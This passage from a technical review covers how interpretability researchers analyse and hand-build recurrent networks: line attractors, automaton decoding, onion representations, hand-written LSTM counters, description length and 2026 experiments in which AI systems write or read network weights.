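The choice of constant input also matters, especially for character networks, which always receive some character as input. For example, if a network tracks parity with two well-separated states, both are stable fixed points when the input is always 0, but neither is when the input is always 1, because the network alternates between them. An analysis with no input might give yet another result, and it would describe a condition that never occurs when the network reads text.

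### Line attractors in sentiment networks

The best-known result of this method on natural language comes from networks that classify whole reviews instead of predicting characters. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, trained LSTMs, GRUs and two simpler designs to judge whether a review was positive or negative. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, they found about 500 approximate fixed points along a curve that ran in the direction the output layer reads.

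At each of these points, the slowest-fading direction ran along the curve, with a τ of around 1,000 words. The average review had about 175 words, so the effect of a push along the curve could last for the whole review. Positive words moved the state one way along the curve, negative words moved it the other way, and neutral words hardly moved it. This arrangement is a line attractor, in which the state returns quickly to the line but keeps its position along it. The network was mostly keeping a running total of positive and negative words. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found the same mechanism in nearly all combinations of network design and dataset. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), with N classes instead of two, the attractors form a simplex with N - 1 dimensions, such as a triangle for three classes.

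The linear approximation predicted the LSTM's next hidden state with an error of around 10%. These errors built up over a whole review, and the linearised network classified reviews much less accurately than the LSTM. A running total also ignores word order, so it can't explain how a network handles "not bad".

In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) showed that word order matters to a GRU: shuffling the words of the test reviews lowered its accuracy by about 4 percentage points. They found that words such as "not" and "extremely" push the hidden state off the line, mostly within a single plane. While the state is off the line, the network responds differently to the next words. The state returns to the line after 5 to 10 words.

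The network's initial state was also off the line, in a position that made the network give extra weight to the first words of a review. Removing the part of the initial state that lay in this plane reduced test accuracy by 0.17 points, while removing the part in a random plane had no effect. This is good evidence that the network uses the plane, although the effect on accuracy is small.

### Networks that emulate hidden Markov models

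A network can behave as if it had several discrete states without having a fixed point for each. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained recurrent networks to generate sequences of three symbols with the same statistics as a hidden Markov model. The simplest hidden Markov model had two states, one that almost always emitted the first symbol and one that almost always emitted the third, and it switched state with probability 0.05 at each step. The others were chains of three to five states, a fully connected model with three states, and a loop of four.

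At each step, these networks receive a list of random numbers rather than text, and they have to turn those numbers into random switches between states. The networks that Torre and colleagues analysed had 150 hidden units and 100 random inputs. Training minimised the Sinkhorn divergence between batches of generated and target sequences, roughly the total change needed to turn one batch into the other. The trained networks closely matched the targets in how often each symbol appeared, how often the output changed, and which symbol followed which.

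Without noise, every network settled at a single fixed point, wherever it started. With noise, the hidden state moved around a closed loop, lingering in slow regions that each favoured a different output and crossing quickly between them. Linearising around the fixed point revealed little of this, so the analysis used many short simulations started from different parts of the loop. The most likely symbol stayed the same for more than eight steps on average in the slow regions, and for fewer than two during crossings. In "kick zones" between the slow regions and the crossings, the noise determined whether the state would cross. Networks trained on longer chains represented the additional states as finer gradations in the output probabilities, without developing extra slow regions.

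Torre and colleagues traced the switching to particular connections. In the network trained on the two-state model, six "kick neurons" formed two groups of three, with the neurons in each group exciting one another and inhibiting the other group. Two larger populations, totalling about 70 neurons, accumulated noise and drove the kick neurons towards their firing threshold. When the researchers silenced the kick neurons or cut off their noise input, the network stayed in one slow region. Doubling the activity made the state overshoot the opposite region. Similar changes to neurons outside the noise-accumulating populations left the switching intact.

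These interventions are strong evidence that the kick neurons cause the switches. They don't show that the circuit is sufficient, because Torre and colleagues didn't build a network from just these parts. The two-state target is equally likely to switch however long it has been in a state, but the researchers describe the network's switching as quasi-periodic, which suggests more regular intervals. Comparing how often symbols and pairs of neighbouring symbols appear in the output wouldn't reveal that difference.

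A natural hand-built model of this network might have two stable states and a 5% chance of switching between them. Its outputs could closely match the network's, but its internal dynamics would be wrong. The network's dynamics may not occur in character predictors, whose hidden states receive no random input. All of the targets here were also small and symmetric.

### Decoding automaton states

A researcher who has a candidate automaton can use a decoder to test whether the network's hidden states encode the automaton's states. A linear decoder computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state for each automaton state, and picks the automaton state with the highest sum. Its training labels come from running the automaton on the same strings as the network.

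Michalenko and colleagues trained networks on random regular languages and decoded automaton states from the networks' hidden states. Accuracy was modest, but nonlinear decoders did no better than linear ones, so the decoders were probably not too simple. Accuracy fell as the automata got larger, up to the maximum of 14 states.

To find groups of states that the decoder recovered better, Michalenko and colleagues repeatedly merged whichever pair of automaton states raised its accuracy the most. Merging always makes the task easier, and with only one state left the decoder can't be wrong, so they compared the results with random merges, which did worse. In a language of simple email addresses, the first merges combined states that read runs of the letters a to d at different places in the address.

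They also tested the transitions by decoding a state, using the automaton to work out which state should follow, and comparing that with the state decoded from the network's next hidden state. This is a stricter test of a mechanism than decoding each state separately. With a few merges, accuracy was high on this test too. However, a merged automaton may accept strings that the original rejects, so a researcher should check whether the network also accepts them before using the merged automaton as a hand-built model.

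Successful decoding doesn't show that the network uses the information. Suppose one hidden unit records the last character, but every weight leading out of that unit is zero. A decoder could read the last character perfectly, yet deleting the unit wouldn't change the network's predictions. Testing whether information affects the output requires an intervention, such as altering a hidden state. Michalenko and colleagues didn't alter any hidden states, so their results show which distinctions are present but not which ones affect the output.

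### Sequences stored by magnitude

Failure to decode a feature from hidden states doesn't show that the network doesn't represent it. Many interpretability methods assume that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of hidden states. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) found small GRUs for which this assumption is false.

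In one study, GRUs learned to read up to nine random symbols from an alphabet of 30 and then repeat them in order. The whole sequence had to pass through one hidden state, and the study tested three hypotheses about how that state stored the symbol at each position. Each test edited the hidden state to change a stored symbol, then checked whether the network produced exactly the edited sequence.

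The first hypothesis was that each position has its own set of directions. The second was that the directions store pairs of neighbouring symbols. The third was that all positions share the same directions, and the size of each symbol's contribution encodes its position. The table shows how often the edits worked.

| Hidden units | Accuracy on the task | Separate positions | Neighbouring pairs | Magnitude |
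|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

A two-dimensional example shows how storage by magnitude works. The symbol a is (1, 0), b is (0, 1), and each position has a tenth of the weight of the one before. The network then stores "abb" as (1, 0.11) and "aab" as (1.1, 0.01). In both cases the component for a is larger, so the network outputs a first. It then receives that a as its next input and subtracts it, leaving (0, 0.11) for "abb" and (0.1, 0.01) for "aab". The larger component now corresponds to the second symbol. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off one symbol to reach the next.

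No direction in this example corresponds to the second position. The second number combines every b in the sequence, so erasing it from the hidden state for "abb" removes both b's. In the real 64-unit networks, neither linear decoders nor a small feedforward network could recover the sequence from the final hidden state. Decoders that worked through the sequence one symbol at a time, feeding each output back in, succeeded.

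A researcher who tried only the two linear hypotheses would have found nothing in the smallest networks, even though they solved the task at least 95% of the time. So in a character network, failing to find a direction for, say, the second letter of the word is weak evidence that the network no longer stores that letter.

Edits based on magnitude also worked on the large networks, although the gates show that these networks store each position in separate units. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the edits can imitate this arrangement because they use a separate set of learned scales for each hidden unit. An intervention can therefore succeed even when it is based on a wrong description of how the network stores information.

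Onion representations suit recall in a fixed order but wouldn't work for looking up an arbitrary position. Csordás and colleagues studied them on an artificial task, where only the smallest GRUs learned no other solution. They say it is unclear whether the representations are useful in more complex real-world tasks.

### A network designed to be explained

Instead of analysing an ordinary network, researchers can train one whose design makes it easy to explain. Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, removed the nonlinear function from the hidden-state update and gave each character its own matrix and constant vector:

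h_t = W_(x_t) h_(t-1) + b_(x_t)

The output layer is the usual one. Apart from the added vector, the update is the same as a weighted automaton's.

Because the update has no nonlinear step, the scores that enter the softmax can be split exactly into a sum. Each earlier character contributes its own vector b, multiplied by the matrices of all the characters after it and then by the output matrix. The remaining terms come from the network's initial state and the output layer's constants. After "annual reve", for example, the letters "reve" alone favour an r, as in "reverse", but adding the contribution from "annual" makes n the most likely next letter, as in "revenue". An ordinary LSTM has no unique split, because the effect of one character depends on the hidden state that the characters before it produced.

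The split is exact for the scores but not for the probabilities, because softmax is nonlinear. Even an exact split can be unhelpful, because it doesn't count the effect of a character's matrix as part of that character's contribution. The one-state parity automaton described earlier, which changes its number's sign at each 1, is a network of this kind with every b equal to zero. The formula therefore attributes the whole prediction to the initial state and nothing to any character, even though the 1s determine the answer.

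On Text8, a simplified extract from Wikipedia, the switched network scored 1.58 BPC and an LSTM scored 1.59, each with up to 1.28 million weights. With only 80,000 weights, the switched network was behind, at 1.92 against 1.85. It did much worse on the Billion Word Benchmark, where it scored 1.4 and the best LSTM scored 1.1. A larger version with 41 million weights, close to the LSTM's 44 million, improved to 1.36. (The scores on this benchmark are strictly bits per byte.)

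Foerster and colleagues also fully reverse-engineered a 35-unit switched network that tracked the nesting depth of two kinds of bracket. Using a linear change of coordinates, they found that only 24 dimensions mattered. In these coordinates, the network stores each depth as the position of a 1 in a row of zeros, and brackets of the matching kind move the 1 along the row. The change of coordinates preserves what the network computes because the update is linear. In an ordinary network, a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, so changing coordinates would alter the computation.

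Equal scores are weak evidence that the switched network and an LSTM use the same mechanism. Even on Text8, the switched network's hidden states spread much more evenly across the available dimensions than those of a GRU or a plain recurrent network. The result shows that a network of this size can reach an LSTM's score on Text8 without a nonlinear hidden-state update. Only studying the LSTM itself can show whether its nonlinearity matters to its predictions. On the Billion Word Benchmark, the LSTM's lead of about 0.3 bits suggests that it does something useful that the simpler design can't easily copy.

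### From structure to numbers

Finding a line attractor or a set of states gives a researcher the form of a hand-built model but not its numbers. For the sentiment networks, the simplest model keeps a running total:

s_t = λ s_(t-1) + a(word_t)

The builder has to choose λ, the push a for every word in the vocabulary, the starting total, and a rule for turning the final total into a probability. For a next-character model, the builder has to choose even more values, because each state requires a probability for every character in the alphabet.

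The builder can deduce these numbers from the network's weights or fit them to data. For the running total, λ is the largest eigenvalue, and a word's push is the part of its input that falls along the slowest direction. The linearised LSTM, whose numbers came from the trained weights, did badly, but a linear model that Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained directly on the reviews was only about 3% less accurate than the original LSTM. The fitted model's accuracy shows that a linear update is enough for most of the task, but not that the LSTM works that way.

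Maheswaranathan and Sussillo fitted part of their own hand-designed model to data. They started with a model that adds up a weight for each word, and added 400 modifier words whose effects fade over the following words. They took this form, and the idea of three sets of extra word weights, from their analysis of the GRU, then set the weights by training on labelled reviews. On Yelp, accuracy rose from 93.57% to 95.63%, compared with 95.84% for the GRU, which closes about 91% of the gap.

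On IMDB film reviews, the same kind of model scored 90.75%, the GRU 89.63%, and the model without modifiers 89.47%. By the same formula, it closed 800% of the gap between the model without modifiers and the GRU. To beat the GRU by this much, it must clearly have learned things from the reviews that the GRU did not. The 91% on Yelp may therefore also partly reflect what the model learned from the reviews, rather than how well it describes the GRU.

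What the builder fits the numbers to also matters:

| Model or test | What came from analysis | What was fitted | Fitted to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearised LSTM (Maheswaranathan and colleagues) | Its form and all its weights | Only the locations of the fixed points | The network's own update |
| Word weights with modifiers (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo) | Its form and the number of weight sets | Word weights, strengths and fading times | Labelled reviews |
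| Magnitude edits (Csordás and colleagues) | The rule linking position to size | A vector for each symbol, and the scales | Sequences from the repeat task |
| Bracket counter (Foerster and colleagues) | The trained weights | A change of coordinates | The network's matrices and hidden states |

Changing the bracket counter's coordinates is harmless because it can't change the network's predictions. Fitting a mechanistic model to the network's predictions, as Suresh and colleagues did for their automata, can reproduce the network's errors as well as its successes, but it can also compensate for wrong states by averaging over them. Fitting to the text or its labels is the riskiest, because the mechanistic model can then score well by learning the task independently of the network.

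Choices such as the number of clusters, the cut-off for calling a state a fixed point, and the number of merges are easy to overlook because they don't look like parameters. If a researcher tries several values and keeps the one with the best score, that value is fitted too. The magnitude edits for a 64-unit GRU use 1,920 numbers for the symbols and 256 for the scales. Csordás and colleagues therefore ran a control in which they fixed two of the four sets of scales so that magnitude could no longer fall off exponentially with position. Accuracy dropped from 87% to 21%, so the symbol vectors and remaining scales could not have produced the 87% by themselves.

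A similar control would work for a hand-built character model. The researcher would fit its free parameters on one text and test it on another, then do the same for a rival model with the same number of free parameters but arbitrary states. If the rival matched the network just as well, the agreement would be due to the fitting, not to the proposed mechanism.

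## Can a network be written by hand to match a trained one?

A builder can also set every weight of a network by reasoning, without fitting to data. Standard recipes exist for building networks that implement a finite automaton, a counter or a stack of limited depth. In the most careful comparison with trained networks, which used a very simple language, training did not produce the hand-built solution.

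### One unit for each state and character

Minsky's 1954 construction gives an Elman network one on/off unit for each pair of an automaton state and a character. The unit for a pair is on when the automaton has just read that character and is now in that state, so exactly one unit is on at a time.

For parity, the four units are "even after 0", "even after 1", "odd after 0" and "odd after 1". As Svete and Cotterell set out the construction, each unit adds up three inputs at every step:

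- The old hidden state sends 1 to every unit that the automaton could reach next. From "even", these are "even after 0" and "odd after 1".
- The new character sends 1 to the units for that character.
- A constant of -1 goes to every unit.

A unit switches on only if its total is above zero, so it needs both the first and the second input. This is what happens when the automaton is in "even" and reads a 1:

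| Unit | From the old state | From the character | Constant | Total | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| even after 0 | 1 | 0 | -1 | 0 | off |
| even after 1 | 0 | 1 | -1 | 0 | off |
| odd after 0 | 0 | 0 | -1 | -1 | off |
| odd after 1 | 1 | 1 | -1 | 1 | on |

If another 1 follows, the old state supports "odd after 0" and "even after 1", the character supports the two units for 1, and only "even after 1" turns on.

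Each unit computes a logical "and". Two units represent "odd" because the network can reach that state in two ways, by reading a 1 in "even" or a 0 in "odd". The next step treats both units alike, so the network never has to compute exclusive-or.

### From states to probabilities

Svete and Cotterell turned the automaton into a next-character predictor by adding only an output layer. One hidden unit is on at a time, so multiplying the output matrix by the hidden state selects a single column. If that column holds the logarithms of the current state's next-character probabilities, softmax recovers the probabilities.

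For the Even process, the columns for "even" hold log 1/2 for both symbols. The columns for "odd" hold log 0 for the symbol 0 and log 1 for the symbol 1. Log 0 is minus infinity, so the builder has to allow infinite weights, replace softmax with a function that can output exact zeros, or accept a small error. If the builder uses -20 instead of minus infinity, the impossible 0 gets a probability of about two in a billion.

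An automaton with N states and K characters needs N × K units in this construction. In 1995 Indyk showed that about K√N units are enough for an automaton that only accepts or rejects strings. Svete and Cotterell proved that this saving doesn't extend to all probabilistic automata, some of which need a number of units proportional to N. The transitions can be compressed, but each state may have a distribution unrelated to the others, and the network has to produce all of them from one shared output matrix.

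In a network for natural text, remembering the context is easier to write by hand than predicting the next character. *War and Peace* uses 87 different characters, which allow 658,503 possible three-character sequences. A network can remember the last three characters with only 261 on/off units, one for each character in each position. Its output matrix then has 22,707 weights, but it can only add up one contribution from each of the three characters, so it can't represent any effect specific to the combination "qui". A table with a separate distribution for every sequence could, but it would contain over 56 million free numbers. A good model needs far fewer, because most of the sequences never occur and many of the others have similar distributions.

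### A counter in a memory cell

No finite automaton can recognise every string of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, because it would need a different state for each count. An automaton that handles up to 1,500 a's needs about 3,000 states. An LSTM can do the same with one number in its memory cell.

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, built such an LSTM from a recipe that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav had described in 2018. An LSTM updates each memory cell by

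c_t = f_t c_(t-1) + i_t g_t

where f_t is the fraction of the old value to keep, g_t is new material between -1 and 1, and i_t is the fraction of it to add. Lan and colleagues gave both gates a constant input of 127, which makes them equal to 1 for all practical purposes. They gave g_t an input of 127 for an a and -127 for a b, so it becomes 1 or -1. The cell then goes up by one at each a and down by one at each b. After "aaab" it holds 2.

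The large weights prevent the cell's value from decaying. With a constant input of 5 instead of 127, the network would keep 99.3% of the cell's value at each step, and after 73 steps 61% of the first a's contribution would remain.

The network has two more memory cells, which both hold a constant 1. A third gate decides which cell is visible to the output layer: one of the constant cells after the start marker, the other after an a, and the counter after a b. The hidden state therefore distinguishes four situations, and the output layer gives each one its own probabilities:

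| Situation | End marker | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the string | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| After an a | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| After a b, with some a's unmatched | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After a b, with every a matched | 1 | 0 | 0 |

These are the true probabilities, because Lan and colleagues generated their strings with a process that adds another pair of letters with probability 0.7. In practice, softmax gives each impossible character a probability of up to about 6 in 100,000.

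### A stack of limited depth

For nested brackets of several types, the network has to store the type and order of every open bracket, so counting isn't enough. An automaton for this language needs a separate state for every possible arrangement of open brackets. With three types of bracket and nesting up to five deep, there are 364 arrangements and six characters, so Minsky's construction would need 2,184 units.

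Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020) showed that a much smaller recurrent network can track nested brackets by storing them in a stack. For three bracket types and a maximum nesting depth of five, the stack can have five slots of three units each. The active unit in a slot indicates the type of bracket stored there. An opening bracket moves every entry down one slot and goes into the top slot. A closing bracket removes the top entry and moves the others up one slot.

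An Elman network applies the same matrix to its hidden state for every character, so that matrix can't move entries up for some characters and down for others. The network instead keeps two copies of the stack. At each step it computes one copy with a bracket added and one with a bracket removed, and the new character sets the copy that doesn't apply to zero. At the next step the network adds the two copies together to recover the stack. The network has 30 units instead of 2,184. A binary code for the bracket types reduces this further for languages with many types. For k types and a depth of m, Hewitt and colleagues needed a number of units proportional to m log k, and they proved that no method's unit count can grow more slowly.

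There is some evidence that training can produce structures of this kind. The bracket network that Foerster and colleagues analyzed was close to what a person might design, although its architecture was unusual.

### A hand-built LSTM against 3,360 training set-ups

Lan and colleagues compared their hand-built counter with trained LSTMs of the same size on the same language. They trained the LSTMs with 3,360 combinations of settings, varying the amount of data, the initial weights, the random seed and the usual precautions against overfitting. The precautions were penalties on large weights, dropout (switching off random units during training) and early stopping (ending training once the loss on separate validation strings stops improving).

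They then picked the network with the lowest validation loss. Its training strings had at most 21 a's, and its validation strings covered every length from 22 to 71 a's. The test covered every length from 1 to 1,500.

The hand-built network made no errors. The trained one handled every string with up to 72 a's but failed from 73 on. It gave too much probability to the end marker one character early, so it accepted strings with a b missing. One of its memory cells had clearly become a counter, but it was inaccurate. It didn't reach 73, and it dipped slightly below zero near the end of the string. Lan and colleagues couldn't tell what the other two cells did.

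The trained network's test accuracy of 77.3% is misleadingly high. It is the share of correct predictions from the first b onwards, and a long string has many easy b's before the difficult end. About 95% of the test strings were longer than any the network could handle.

The table gives the losses on the training set. Each is the lowest that Lan and colleagues found in a small region around the network, and the penalties have a strength of 0.1.

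| | Hand-built | Best trained | Best trained without early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss | 0.358 | 0.358 | 0.357 |
| With a penalty on absolute weights (L1) | 250 | 16.7 | 18.5 |
| With a penalty on squared weights (L2) | 37,200 | 42.3 | 58.0 |
| Description length, in bits | 3,920 | 5,880 | 5,870 |

A prediction loss of 0.358 is about 0.52 bits per character. This is almost exactly the entropy of the process that generated the strings, so neither network had room to improve. Their scores match to three decimal places because strings long enough to expose the trained network's fault almost never occur in the data.

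The hand-built LSTM and ARC's hand-built network for finding the second-largest number are both excellent models of their tasks but flawed models of the trained networks. A more faithful LSTM would need a counter that drifts as the trained one does. Lowering the 127s until the counter leaks by the right amount might achieve this, but Lan and colleagues didn't try to reproduce the drift.

This evidence covers only one language and one tiny architecture, but Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav also found in 2018 that LSTMs trained on this language could fail with as few as 256 a's. Lan and colleagues knew of no network trained by gradient descent that performed well, on this language or similar ones, with strings orders of magnitude longer than its training strings.

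### Why training misses the correct network

Lan and colleagues argue that the fault lies in the objective that training minimises, rather than in bad luck or too little training. In a sample of 950 strings, the lengths never occur in exactly the true proportions, so a network that copies the sample's proportions will have a lower loss than one that gives the true probabilities. The best network trained without early stopping or penalties copied the sample in this way. Its loss was slightly lower than the hand-built network's, but its test accuracy was only 65%.

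Penalties on large weights are supposed to prevent this by favouring simple networks, but they would break the hand-built counter, which relies on 13 weights of size 127 and three of size 254. The absolute values of these weights add up to 2,413, so an L1 penalty with a strength of 0.1 adds about 241 to a prediction loss of 0.358. Gradient descent would immediately shrink the weights, and the counter would start to leak.

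Lan and colleagues checked this by moving away from the hand-built network in two random directions and computing the loss at each point of a grid. With either penalty, the network at the lowest point had a better loss but worse accuracy than the hand-built one. El-Naggar and colleagues had proved in 2023 that, for a simpler recurrent network, the weights for exact counting are not at an optimum of the usual loss functions.

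The alternative is to minimise description length, which is the number of bits needed to write down the network plus the number needed to encode the training strings with its help. Lan and colleagues write each weight as a fraction and encode its sign, numerator and denominator in binary, with larger whole numbers taking more bits. A weight of 127 takes 19 bits because its denominator is 1, while a weight of 0.337 takes 41 bits because it has to be written as 337/1000. By contrast, the L2 penalty for 127 is over 100,000 times the penalty for 0.337.

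By this measure, the hand-built network is 1,960 bits shorter than the best trained one. The two networks encode the strings about equally well, so nearly all of the difference comes from the trained network's over-precise weights. The hand-built network was also the lowest point on its grid.

That grid covers only a two-dimensional slice of a space with about a hundred dimensions, so an inaccurate network with a shorter description could exist elsewhere. The paper also doesn't train an LSTM to minimise description length. Gradient descent can't minimise it, because the number of bits jumps up and down as a weight changes. In earlier work, Lan and colleagues instead evolved networks by random variation and selection, which produced networks that were correct on strings of any length for this language and several others.

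Description length, unlike bits per character, accounts for the size of a hand-built model, but it favors the simplest good account of the text. Describing a trained network's faults takes extra bits that don't shorten the encoding of ordinary text. To test a mechanistic account by description length, a researcher would have to encode the network's own predictions, including those for the rare strings on which it fails.

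### Writing facts into weights

Predicting natural text also requires many arbitrary associations, such as which letters complete which names. In 2026 a public challenge invited people to write network weights that store such associations, without using gradient descent. Each "fact" is a random pair of input tokens with a random label, so there is no pattern to exploit. The network has a single hidden layer and is feedforward rather than recurrent.

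The organisers' own solution assigns a group of hidden units to each label. It sets the input weights so that all of a label's units are inactive when the input is one of that label's facts. The output layer gives those units negative weights, so the correct label scores exactly zero, and a wrong label scores less than zero if any of its units is active. At 90% accuracy, the number of facts this network can store grows with its size about as fast as for a trained network, but a trained network of the same size stores 9.7 times as many. When the organisers wrote only the input weights by hand and trained the output weights, the fully trained network stored 3.5 times as many.

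Trained networks seem to do the opposite of this solution and use the set of active units to mark a fact. The organisers treat storage capacity as a first step and eventually want hand-written weights that also resemble trained ones.

Within days of publishing the challenge, they reported that AI agents had found hand-written solutions that store about as many facts as trained networks, and sometimes slightly more. They had not yet published these solutions and had asked the agents to look for ones that also resemble trained weights.

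In another reply, a respondent examined a version of the network that had done unusually badly, storing at most 504 facts after training. When the respondent copied in the weights of a similar network that had learned 672 facts, it got all 672 right. As with the LSTM counter, the network could implement a better solution than gradient descent found.

### AI systems as the builders

Writing weights by hand is slow, and in late 2026 researchers began giving the work to AI systems. According to *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), a group at MIT introduced the term "weight-space programming" in a blog post on 2 November 2026. The term refers to a general-purpose language model reading or writing another network's weights directly, without gradient descent.

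In the group's best-known experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote a network of 20,486 weights that plays a miniature version of the video game Breakout, in a single reply and without running any code. The network scored 517, while one of the same design scored 25 after 500 million steps of reinforcement learning. Trained networks scored higher on two other games, Seaquest (89 to 53) and Asterix (55 to 53) (Kundu, 2026, *Same Fix, Different Weights*).

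In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the Breakout experiment three times and got scores of 514, 550 and 307. They add that the trained network was probably a weak baseline, since a carefully tuned one has scored about 679, though possibly in a different set-up.

Their analysis shows how different a written network is from a trained one. In the original written Breakout network, only 815 of the 20,486 weights are not zero, and many of these are in the hundreds, so the units act as on/off switches. The trained network uses nearly all of its weights, and half of them are smaller than 0.08. Goworek and colleagues then asked two AI systems to translate a written Breakout network into Python by inspecting its weights. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. The systems' translations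 of written networks that played badly were just as accurate and reproduced the networks' mistakes.

A mechanistic account should aim for that kind of agreement, but these networks were programs to begin with. Astra averaged only 49.6% accuracy when it had to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, a task with no short program. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82%, and a trained network of the same size reaches 96.7%. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) also describes the written networks in its experiments as programs in network form. Even one ordinary training update removed most of a written game-playing network's success.

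Ok and Lee (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, are among the few to include recurrent networks. They had three AI systems write weights for 15 existing designs, including recurrent ones, and tested them on multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, averaged 43.1% across these designs, compared with 25% for guessing. When the systems could choose their own design, all three wrote a list of facts in plain sentences and compiled it into a lookup table. Claude's best table scored 54.4%, while a small language model with ordinary training scored 82.1%. In the tables that Ok and Lee tested, deleting one written line changed only about one answer in 3,530, so a person can easily trace and correct the model's mistakes. None of these tests measured bits per character.

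### Can AI systems read trained weights?

Results are weaker when an AI system has to explain a trained network by reading weights that gradient descent produced. The MIT group reported that Astra could name the game that a small network had learned to play. Goworek and colleagues confirmed this, but found that most of the information was in the first layer, where a person can also see the positions of objects on the board by plotting a simple heat map. They trained networks on three new games and found that Astra recovered the layout but usually missed the rules. For example, it wrongly described the player in a Whac-A-Mole game as collecting moles by stepping on them.

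Familiar training data can also make an interpretation of a network's weights look better than it is. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers. Claude correctly recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of animal and vehicle pictures. But it also named CIFAR-10 for all three networks trained on pictures of fast food, and it described a satellite-image classifier as a classifier of animal photos.

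Ahmed then took a CIFAR-10 network and changed the order of its outputs. Claude still found the two groups of outputs, which do correspond to vehicles and animals. But it labelled the individual classes in their standard order, so it was wrong about every pair of classes it interpreted. It had worked out the grouping from the weights and filled in the names from memory. Most of these tests were single runs with one AI system, and Ahmed doesn't present them as a refutation of the MIT results.

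Kundu's experiments are closer to the subject because they include three character-level language models, although these are transformers. Claude saw only the middle layers of each one. In all 15 runs, its answer included the component that copies earlier text, which Kundu had identified by measurement. It also said each time that the network had learned English, though one had learned Python code and another romanised Japanese. An AI system may therefore find a standard mechanism in a network and still be wrong about what the network uses it for. In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) similarly found that the best agents could read small networks and write working controllers but couldn't yet repair language models.

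### Rebuilding a network from 200 words

*Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of explanations that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of them. One AI session describes a network in at most 200 words. A fresh session must then rebuild the network from only the description and the task. If the description left out something essential, the two networks should differ.

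The originals were transformers that Claude had written for 13 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and multiplication, and four language tasks. One of them finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly replacing them with their difference and the smaller of the two. Starting from 12 and 8, it gets 4 and 8, then 4 and 4, then 0 and 4, and finally 4 and 0, which gives the answer 4. The network uses the same three hidden units for each replacement and repeats the step 1,000 times, so it is the most similar of these models to a recurrent network.

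All the rebuilt networks for the algorithmic tasks were 100% accurate on new examples. This is weak evidence that the descriptions were useful, because Claude had already solved every one of these tasks without a description when it wrote the originals. Network size is better evidence. The rebuilt networks had on average 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals with a description, and 2,043 times as many without one. The descriptions clearly conveyed the compact design as well as how to solve the task.

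The language tasks, which involve classifying sentences rather than predicting text, are a harder test because they have no perfect solution to rediscover. The network for judging sentiment, for example, detects 1,515 hand-written word patterns and reverses positive evidence that follows a word such as "not". Rebuilt networks were about 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the originals. Their predictions correlated with the originals' at 0.74 on average, compared with 0.51 for networks rebuilt without a description.

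The same procedure would suit a mechanistic account of a recurrent network. One researcher would write the account, another would build a model from it, and a third model built without the account would serve as the control. Mehta and colleagues had an easier task because they started with networks that an AI system had written to be understandable, whereas a trained network may have no accurate 200-word description.

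### Natural text

No published hand-built model appears to come close to matching the bits per character of a recurrent network trained on natural text. The hand-written networks that match or beat trained ones do so on formal languages, algorithms, simple games and random facts. Most of those from 2026 are not recurrent.

The closest thing to a hand-built text predictor is an n-gram table, which gets its probabilities from data. The constructions above could add the quotation flag and line counter that such a table lacks. The resulting model would have hand-written memory but fitted probabilities, so any success would need to be tested with the same controls as other fitted models.

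## Can an account match the score and still be wrong?

A hand-built model can score exactly the same bits per character (BPC) as the trained network even if the account behind it is wrong. A different mechanism can produce the same predictions, errors in different places can cancel in the average, and the contexts that would reveal the difference may be too rare to affect the score.

### Same outputs, different steps

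*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes two small circuits that take four binary inputs and output 1 exactly when an even number of them are 1. In the first circuit, one gate checks whether the first two inputs are equal, another checks whether the last two are equal, and a final gate checks whether those two results are equal. The second circuit computes the output from all four inputs in one step. It also checks whether the first two inputs are equal, but nothing later in the circuit uses the result.

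The two circuits give the same output on all 16 possible inputs, so comparing those outputs can't tell them apart. An internal change can distinguish them, because flipping the result of the first check reverses one circuit's output and leaves the other's unchanged.

### Errors that cancel

Two predictors that give heads probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 get the same score on a fair coin. A builder who tunes a model to the network's score can accidentally match that score without matching the network's predictions. For example, the network that loses track of parity after ten 1s scores about 0.677 BPC on the Even process, while the exact two-state automaton scores 0.667. Smoothing the automaton with λ = 0.043 raises its score to 0.677 too.

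The two models still behave differently. After an odd number of 1s, the smoothed automaton always gives the impossible 0 a probability of about 2%, while the network rules out the 0 until it no longer tracks whether the count is odd, and then gives the 0 a probability of 1/2. The automaton's divergence from the network is about 0.03 bits per character, so measuring it would reveal a disagreement that the score gap doesn't show.

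### Strings too rare to count

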